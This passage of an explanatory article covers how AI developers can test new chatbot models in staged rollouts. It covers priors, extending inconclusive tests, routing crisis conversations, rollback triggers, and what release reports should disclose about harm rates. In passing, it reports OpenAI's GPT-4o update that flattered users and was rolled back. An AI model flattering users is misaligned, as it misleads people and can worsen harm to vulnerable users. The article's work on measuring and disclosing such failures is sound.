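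The prior probability of a rise should be based on the record of earlier releases, replayed conversations and expert testers' judgments. OpenAI's replay method correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 cases. If it were equally reliable for crisis failures, a forecast that the rate will fall would lower a 20% prior to about 8%. Testers' doubts should raise the probability. OpenAI overruled such doubts when it released its flattering GPT-4o update, and later committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good.

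A team eager to ship can pick a prior of 1%, so the developer should record the prior before the rollout, have people outside the team choose it, and check whether a less favourable one would change the decision. A real calculation should also include larger and smaller rises, and the possibility that the new model is better.

### What to do with an inconclusive result

A result is inconclusive when the confidence interval includes both no change and a rise above the margin. The developer should usually extend the test, and also enlarge it if the data already rule out a very large rise. A second week at 1% would raise the chance of detecting a 20% rise from 26% to about 43%. A week at 5% would have a 73% chance of detecting it and would cause about 30 extra failures. The plan should set a maximum length and use sequential boundaries, because a developer who keeps extending disappointing tests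 until they pass will eventually ship a worse model.

In the meantime, the service can route crisis conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI suggested for GPT-5.1. If a screen catches the conversations that produce 90% of failures and sends them to the old model, a 20% rise adds about 60 failures a week at full release instead of 600. Routing prevents far fewer of the new model's extra failures if they happen mostly in conversations where people only hint at their plans, because the screen is more likely to miss those.

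The developer could also ship with preset rollback triggers, but these are a poor substitute for a larger test. If 95% of users get the new model and 5% stay on the old one, a one-week test has about 71% power to detect a 20% rise, almost the same as with a 5% rollout. A model with that rise would add 570 failures during the week, compared with 30 in the 5% rollout. Triggers are more suitable when earlier stages have ruled out all but a small rise.

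Each trigger should have a numerical threshold, a specified data source and a named person who will act on it. The threshold could be the boundary of a sequential alarm or an estimated total of 500 extra failures. In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, the algorithm can only increase the rollout fraction, up to a maximum of 50%, or return it to zero. The final step to all users depends on a separate power calculation. One shocking conversation should prompt an immediate review and perhaps a fix, but it cannot show that failures have become more common, because the old model also fails 3,000 people a week.

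Developers should rehearse the rollback and prepare a partial remedy that they can apply faster. When OpenAI recognized the GPT-4o problem on a Sunday, it changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then began the full rollback on Monday. If the failure rate has risen 20% on the service with 10 million users, each day of delay adds about 86 failures.

Holding the release is the right choice when other evidence already points to a rise, the failures are severe, or the new model offers little benefit. The developer should state what evidence would end the hold, such as a replay of a million conversations or a fix followed by a new test. Otherwise the old model may stay in use long after the reason for keeping it no longer applies.

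### What a release report should disclose

Outsiders can judge a claim of "no observed increase" only if they know how large an increase the test could have missed. Few reports give enough information to work this out. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the documents described how strongly the observations depended on one another.

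Kaur also gives an example of why the unit matters. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave at least one response worse than a fixed refusal for four of 328 prompts. Because Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, readers can't calculate the share of responses that were bad.

For a staged rollout, the report should include:

- the definition of a failure, the unit counted, and whether the definition changed since the last release
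- the dates, the number of users in each arm, and how the developer assigned them
- the number of confirmed failures in each arm, and the rate ratio with its confidence interval
- the margin or smallest detectable rise, and whether the developer chose it before seeing the data
- the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, with the number of human labels behind them
- how many times the developer checked the results, and how many kinds of harm it tested
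- the comparison with a fixed earlier model as well as with the immediate predecessor
- any routing or filters active during the test, the decision rule, and any departure from it

In the worked example, 35 of 100,000 users on the new model encountered a confirmed failure, compared with 2,970 of 9.9 million on the old one. The rate ratio is 1.17, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 1.62, so the rise is not statistically significant, but a rise of 60% cannot be ruled out.

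A company that does not want to publish how many people its chatbot fails could still publish the ratio and the interval. Readers could infer from the interval's width that the smaller arm had a little over 30 failures, which is most of what they need to judge the test's power, without learning the number of users or the failure rate.
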